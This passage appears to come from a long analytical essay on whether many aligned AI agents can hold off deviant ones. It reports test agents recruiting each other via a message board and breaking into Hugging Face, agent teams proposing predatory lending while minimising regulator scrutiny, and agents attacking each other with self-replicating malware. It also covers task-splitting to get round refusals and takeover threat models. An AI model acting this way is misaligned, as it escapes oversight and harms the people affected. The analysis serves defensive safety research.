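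The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than single agents in all 12 tasks. The gap was especially large in a task about a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team running the same model scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent identified targeting the most profitable customers as predatory lending, refused to do it, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. It also planned to minimise regulators' scrutiny.

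Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the division of labour. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering the purpose of the whole project. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal once the work was split up. Some consultants raised concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. At OpenAI, by contrast, the veto on emailing a stranger worked because another agent had asked for it.

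The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave similar results to Opus 4.1, but the gap in ethics was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Models from other companies also showed smaller gaps, though they scored lower on ethics to begin with. Shen and colleagues measured ethics against Anthropic's own principles for Claude. The organisation's layout made little difference.

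These proposals undermine the assumption that a developer can test each agent separately, find no deviants, and conclude that the group is safe. But the clients were imaginary and the harm was ordinary corporate misconduct, so the proposals do not show that a team of aligned agents would help cause a catastrophe.

An outsider can exploit the same weakness. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for cyber espionage. Anderson says the hackers had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Only the hackers were deviant, but they could use the abilities of agents that would probably have refused the whole job.

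### One bad agent in a team

Other experiments have deliberately put a bad agent into a group. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues introduced mistakes into the work of agents in small teams. The damage depended on how the team was organised. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent when one agent directed two others who also talked to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent under two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge each other's output, or adding an agent to review messages, recovered much of the lost performance.

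This supports the majority's side of the argument, but only for tasks in which other agents can correct an error before it matters. The faulty agents also made mistakes without trying to hide them or persuade the others. A deviant agent with direct access to something dangerous could use it without first passing its work to another agent.

Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied influence more directly. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name for something and earned a reward when their choices matched, until the whole population settled on one name. The experimenters then added agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority of these agents could make the whole population switch to their name, and the size needed varied between models.

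Such a threshold protects a population against a lone deviant. Suppose an agent switches only if at least three of the last five agents it met used the new name. If 1 per cent of the population is committed to the new name, an agent reaches this threshold in about one in 100,000 sets of five meetings. If 30 per cent is committed, it does so 16 per cent of the time. A deviant agent might therefore convert no others by example until other agents were also committed to the new name.

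Harmful behaviour may not need a majority to spread, though. The agents in this experiment were rewarded for matching their partners, so an agent that switched early lost rewards. At OpenAI, an agent that joined the attack sought a benefit that didn't depend on the others joining, and it could learn the method from a single message.

### When does the number of deviants grow?

A simple model borrowed from the study of epidemics shows what decides whether one deviant becomes many. Let R be the average number of other agents that each deviant converts before it runs out of agents to persuade or somebody shuts it down. One deviant produces R converts on average, they produce R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, these numbers shrink, and the total, including the first deviant, averages 1/(1 − R). The table below applies the earlier formula for pooled budgets to 1,001 agents and 100 fronts, and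 assumes that all the deviants are still running when they strike:

| R | Average number of deviants in the end | Chance of a breach with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 75% |

Keeping R below 1 prevents runaway spread but may not protect the fronts. An R of 0.9 removes most of the advantage of a thousand-to-one majority. These figures are averages, and in practice many deviants would convert nobody while a few would start long chains.

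If R is above 1, the number of deviants can grow until few agents are left to convert. At R = 2, one deviant becomes more than a thousand in nine rounds. Growth isn't certain, because the first deviant may fail to convert anyone. If conversions occur independently and at random, a chain that starts with one deviant dies out 20 per cent of the time at R = 2 and 82 per cent of the time at R = 1.1. But if ten deviants start separate chains at R = 1.1, at least one chain survives 86 per cent of the time.

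R is the product of three things that defenders can influence: how many agents a deviant reaches each day, the fraction of them it converts, and how many days it stays active. A deviant that reaches 20 agents a day, converts one in 20 and stays active for three days has an R of 3. Shutting it down after half a day reduces R to 0.5. If it stays active for all three days, halving both its daily contacts and the fraction it converts reduces R to 0.75.

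OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents sooner on 27 June, when its security staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents kept using the shared service until it broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later.

The fraction of agents a deviant converts depends on who receives its message. Suppose 5 per cent of agents are stuck on an impossible task, and a deviant can convert 60 per cent of those and none of the others. If it contacts 20 agents at random, it converts 0.6 of an agent on average, and the chain dies out. If it posts on a message board that only stuck agents find, and 20 of them read it, it converts 12 on average. A test of how easily the average agent is persuaded would therefore miss the danger from places where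 susceptible agents gather.

The number of agents posting on the message board grew from one to 53 in the first three hours, but reached only 76 after six. Had it kept growing at the same pace, as in an epidemic with a constant R, it would have passed 2,800 by then. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. This pattern would be expected if most of the agents that were ready to join found the board quickly and the supply then ran out. The epidemic model fits a deviant agent that converts well-behaved ones better than it fits this incident, in which a shared cause seems to have prepared the agents beforehand.

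### Would a larger group be more dangerous?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not cause a catastrophe, but Anderson argues that future groups will tend to have more ambitious goals. An agent can usually reach a modest goal alone, but it needs help with an ambitious one and so has more reason to recruit. As models improve, the agents that still get stuck will be those with the most ambitious goals. Groups that survive attempts to shut them down will also tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden.

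Anderson considers the evidence from July mixed. The agents sought each other out after they got stuck, as his argument predicts. But the group kept to its original aim over several days, even with hundreds of members and access to another company's systems. One leading member seemed to lose interest when it found no link between Hugging Face and its own test.

Deviant agents may also oppose each other. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use in a shared codebase. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Agents that fight like this would not combine their resources, so ten of them could be much weaker than the pooled calculation implies, although each could still make its own attempt on the weakest front.

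## Can aligned AI systems hold off an equally capable misaligned one?

Even a misaligned agent that recruits no others may be as capable as any system defending against it. Optimists think this matters little as long as aligned systems hold most of the resources, because those systems can do anything the misaligned agent can do, on a larger scale. The best-known version of this argument is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

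### Copying the other side's strategy

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some board games, both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. The argument requires only that the strategy be open to both players.

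Christiano imagines that misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of "flexible" influence. This is influence, such as money, that they can decide how to use later. The humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and should end up with 99 per cent of the influence.

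The arithmetic comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total, so the shares add up to 1. The games are symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions swap shares. Taylor proves that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be.

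To prove this, she splits the majority into k − 1 teams, each the size of the minority, with any leftover players acting as they like. Each team independently picks its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, every team expects the same share as the minority, so the minority can expect at most 1/k. With 1,000 aligned agents and one deviant, k is 1,001 and the majority can expect to keep at least 99.9 per cent.

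The teams don't have to coordinate with each other, which helps when the majority belongs to many owners. But they have to know the minority's strategy, and Taylor admits that copying it may be hard when the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. In reply to a similar worry, Christiano says an aligned AI could find the strategy without watching the misaligned AI, by using the same kind of reasoning the misaligned AI used.

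### The exceptions Christiano lists

Christiano describes eleven ways his assumption could fail. He considers a failure of alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI only with the wrong goals, building one helps only those who share those goals. The other ways matter more here because they can apply even when most systems are aligned.

Several of them arise because aligned systems have people to protect. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten to release a plague, which would not harm paperclips, or to wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano adds that machines rely on complicated infrastructure, so they may be more vulnerable than people. As an extreme measure, people could go into cold storage until the danger passed, though he expects most of them would hate a world that made this necessary.

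If an aligned system's goal is to do whatever its user wants, an attacker can also redirect the system by persuading the user to want something else. Users could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but few would accept that. Some goals may also be easier to argue for than others, which would let supporters of a simple ideology persuade users in ways that people with more complicated values can't.

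Threats are even harder to copy. Suppose 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another. The 1 per cent may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't credibly make the same threat because it has far more to lose. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but thinks it could be a big one.

Christiano worries less about recklessness, where an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use risky technologies that cautious agents avoid, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier to him than causing it by accident. The computer engineer Wei Dai points out in the comments that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI with that goal. Christiano agrees that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, but he still regards his assumption as a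 plausible default.

### Where a single attack breaks the reasoning

In Taylor's theorem, the shares add up to 1 whatever the players do, but a best-shot attack that destroys everything reduces the total to zero.

Suppose a misaligned agent among 1,000 aligned ones uses a strategy with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the world. The aligned agents' expected share of influence falls from 99.9 per cent to just under 50, and the misaligned agent's falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.05. The ratio between them is still 1,000 to 1, but the aligned agents can expect to have only half as much to influence. Copying the strategy would make matters worse. If two aligned agents also used it, and each attempt independently had the same chance of success, the world's chance of survival would fall from a half to an eighth.

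The reasoning fails at a different step if the attack leaves the attacker in charge. If a misaligned AI kills everyone with a plague and keeps the factories, the shares still add up to 1, and the AI holds all of them. Symmetry fails in this case, because an aligned system that released the same plague would kill the people it serves.

Outnumbering a misaligned agent might not protect the aligned ones, even if the attack harmed only computers. Suppose any of the 1,001 agents could disable all the others and take over their machines. If all of them tried, each would be equally likely to strike first, and an aligned agent would win 99.9 per cent of the time. But well-behaved systems won't attack everyone else at the first opportunity, as those odds require. They also couldn't wait and respond in kind, because the first strike would have disabled them.

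The assumption is therefore most convincing where total effort decides the outcome, as in markets and elections. Some critics reject it altogether for AI. They argue that a misaligned system can use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people, who have no equivalent weapon against it. They also expect the majority to quarrel and its precautions to make its systems less capable. Another critic thinks a hidden group with 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would probably win. In the contest with pooled budgets, that share gives an even chance when there are 399 fronts. His claim is therefore reasonable if a catastrophe could happen in hundreds of separate ways, but much too pessimistic if there are only ten.

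### A scenario exercise that the defenders lost

Around 2025, AI researchers and current and former officials in Washington acted out a crisis in which an AI openly turned against its makers. The players had every server in the world unplugged, but doing this properly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. When they discussed the result, most agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power.

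The exercise provides little evidence about whether aligned systems can beat a misaligned one, because the players had also unplugged the systems that might have helped them. A single game would be weak evidence in any case, since defenders could lose it even if they would win four out of five such games. The players also judged the outcome by discussion, so it depended heavily on what they already believed a very capable AI could do.

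*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of games with more modest aims at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ran one scenario four times with different players, who played senior US security officials for two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories around the world.

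Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely, but that spread was built into the scenario. Smith and colleagues used the games to find out what officials would want to know and what tools they would lack, and intend to judge policies only after many more runs.

The players' main difficulty was identifying the attacker. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. A misaligned AI that concealed its part in an attack could therefore set members of the majority against each other, and their strength would then weaken the defence.

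### The case for many good systems

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known optimists. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, LeCun compares building a robot that could take over the world to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He says it would take many stupid mistakes at once. To reassure those who still worry, he points out that machines already outperform people in narrow fields, and that a $30 toy can beat its owner at chess.

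Defenders could benefit from using specialised AI systems. A system built only to recognise and shut out a misaligned AI does not have to match it at anything else. The misaligned AI has to find computing power, avoid discovery and plan an attack, while the defenders can assign a specialist to counter each task. LeCun also expects good AI systems to stop bad ones, and with a thousand times the resources, the good systems could run many specialists.

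A misaligned AI might also hide somewhere remote and build factories that build more factories. Optimists can reply that aligned systems can build such factories too, and would start with far more of them. If both sides grow at the same rate, the misaligned share stays at 0.1 per cent.

But the majority may not choose to grow that fast, since people would object to covering the countryside with factories. Suppose the deviant doubles its resources every month and the majority every year. With 100 fronts and a starting ratio of 1,000 to 1, the odds are even in less than four months. The optimists' reply therefore depends on the majority finding the hidden factories early or being willing to match their growth.

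LeCun's comparison with the car is a weaker answer to the argument about a single deviant, because it gives reason to think that most engineers will build safe systems, and the argument requires only one exception. He also says, in remarks quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, that AI would want to dominate people only if it were specifically designed to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being designed to do so, though they showed no wish to dominate anyone.

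According to one reply in the same discussion, the real disagreement is instead about how much warning people will get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop if they couldn't make their systems safe. OpenAI decided to let its tests continue despite an early warning, which is a bad sign on the second point.

The optimists argue more convincingly for the value of a strong defence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would also withstand one that obeyed a criminal, a rogue state or a power-hungry company. With such infrastructure, even AI models that anyone can download would no longer threaten humanity's survival. Solving alignment would not achieve this, because an aligned system can still have a dangerous owner. This is a good reason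 to try to build such a defence, whatever the chance of success.

### Defenders need permission

How much the law restricts aligned systems depends on who runs them. A private security company's AI may remove a misaligned agent from a computer if its owner agrees. Without the owner's consent, perhaps only an AI run by the police could act, and only if the agent had broken their country's laws. The police would have no grounds to intervene against an agent that gained power entirely through legal purchases.

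In the RAND game, the US government also could not see what the agents were doing on private networks unless the operators told it, and it had few ways to switch off particular machines. Many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would also need.

If the majority may use only a fraction f of its resources, the defender in the contest has fX units instead of X. A majority of 1,000 to 1 that guards 100 fronts normally faces a 5 per cent risk of a breach. The risk rises to 10 per cent if the majority may use only half its resources, and to 50 per cent if it may use only a tenth.

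Much of this handicap is avoidable. Cloud companies can write contracts that let them stop an agent as soon as it attacks someone else. A legislature can let a public body act within minutes and have a court review the decision afterwards. Owners can also fix and isolate their own machines without anyone's permission. The RAND players listed several steps worth taking whoever the attacker was, including protecting critical infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These remedies do little about a misaligned agent on servers in a country that refuses to cooperate.

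### When the deviant is more capable or acts first

Let b be the deviant's ability advantage, the factor by which it achieves more with each unit of resources than the majority does. The deviant then fights as if it had bY units. For 1,000 aligned agents and one deviant on 100 fronts, the formula gives:

| Deviant's ability advantage (b) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 25% |
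| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 95% |

With 100 fronts, a tenfold advantage cancels a thousand-to-one majority. In general, the deviant needs an advantage of b = X/(nY) for even odds, which is a hundredfold with ten fronts and none with 1,000. As before, the risks below that point depend on the attacker being able to save up its resources. If luck decides each front and both budgets are strict limits, a tenfold advantage raises the risk from 9.5 to 63 per cent.

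Precautions that slow the aligned majority have the same effect as making the deviant more capable. If safety checks make every aligned system half as productive, the deviant gains a twofold advantage without improving. This advantage multiplies with any the deviant already has. For example, a deviant that is twice as capable has even odds against a majority that is allowed to use only a fifth of its own resources.

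A single multiplier favours the defenders in one respect, because it assumes that quantity can always make up for a lack of ability. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two newer models succeeded. If only the newest model can recognise a certain kind of attack, a thousand older ones may not help defend against it.

But a tenfold gap is far from inevitable. A deviant agent will often run the same model as many of the systems defending against it, which makes b equal to 1. The most dangerous case is a new model that turns out to be misaligned inside the company that built it, before anyone else has one as good. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping a new model under strict limits until defenders have systems of similar ability. Adding layers also helps, since having ten on every front raises the advantage needed for even odds from 10 to 100.

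The misaligned AI also chooses when to attack, and its opponents may not know that it exists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that military planning overlooks this threat because it assumes that the enemy is a state or some other group of humans. The RAND players wanted a plan ready before any crisis, with a way to identify, track and shut down compromised systems. Such a plan would shorten the delay in responding to a first strike, but it can't help if the first strike is itself the catastrophe. Any target where a single strike could be catastrophic therefore has to be protected beforehand.

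### The risk of arming the defenders

Keeping up with a fast and capable opponent may require people to hand over decisions to their AI systems. Dai sees a basic tension between respecting a user's wishes, including mistaken ones, and competing with a misaligned AI that has no such restraint. A weak chess player with a brilliant adviser will still lose to a brilliant opponent if he insists on understanding every move he makes. Christiano answers that the user can give a broader instruction, such as to make money and keep it under the user's control. The user then has to trust the system with the details.

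Defenders may also need dangerous skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for giving defensive agents offensive abilities because the usual safeguards, such as filters on a model's training data and answers, rest on assumptions about attackers that become less reliable as AI agents improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up offence, and that systems that help a government analyse huge amounts of data could also be used for surveillance and social control.

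An attacker may be able to turn these powers against their owners. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* predicts that defensive AI will restore the balance in the long run, but notes that the defending agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads.

Suppose new powers would make the thousand aligned agents twice as effective and so cut the risk of a breach from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning deviant, and the new powers would let a deviant agent cause a catastrophe alone, the total risk would rise to about 12 per cent. The powers would reduce the total risk only if each agent's chance of turning deviant were below about 1 in 39,000. If giving the powers to only ten agents provided the same benefit, the total risk would fall to 2.6 per cent, even with the original 1 in 10,000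 chance. The total risk therefore depends heavily on how many agents hold such powers and whether any of them can use the powers without a second approval.

The most extreme responses to a rogue AI are emergency measures that one government could in principle use alone and at short notice. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools released against the rogue system. According to Vox, the reason to consider such steps is that AI models already run in several data centres at once, and one trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to many more.

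An internet shutdown would also cut off most of the aligned systems. A program that searches other people's computers for the misaligned system might do less damage, but its makers could lose control of it. The Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread much further than the people who released them seem to have expected.

Other defensive powers are less dangerous to hand over. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares two uses of defensive AI in a mathematical model of the financial system. Detection and response help with losses that the system can recover from, but do nothing directly to stop a sudden, irreversible collapse. Prevention acts directly against such a collapse, for example by finding and removing dangerous capabilities that agents don't need, or by setting hard limits in advance that nobody can lift during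 a crisis. The model describes finance, so its results may not carry over to laboratories or power grids. But an agent that can only remove access and tighten limits would be much less useful to capture, as would a monitor that holds no passwords.
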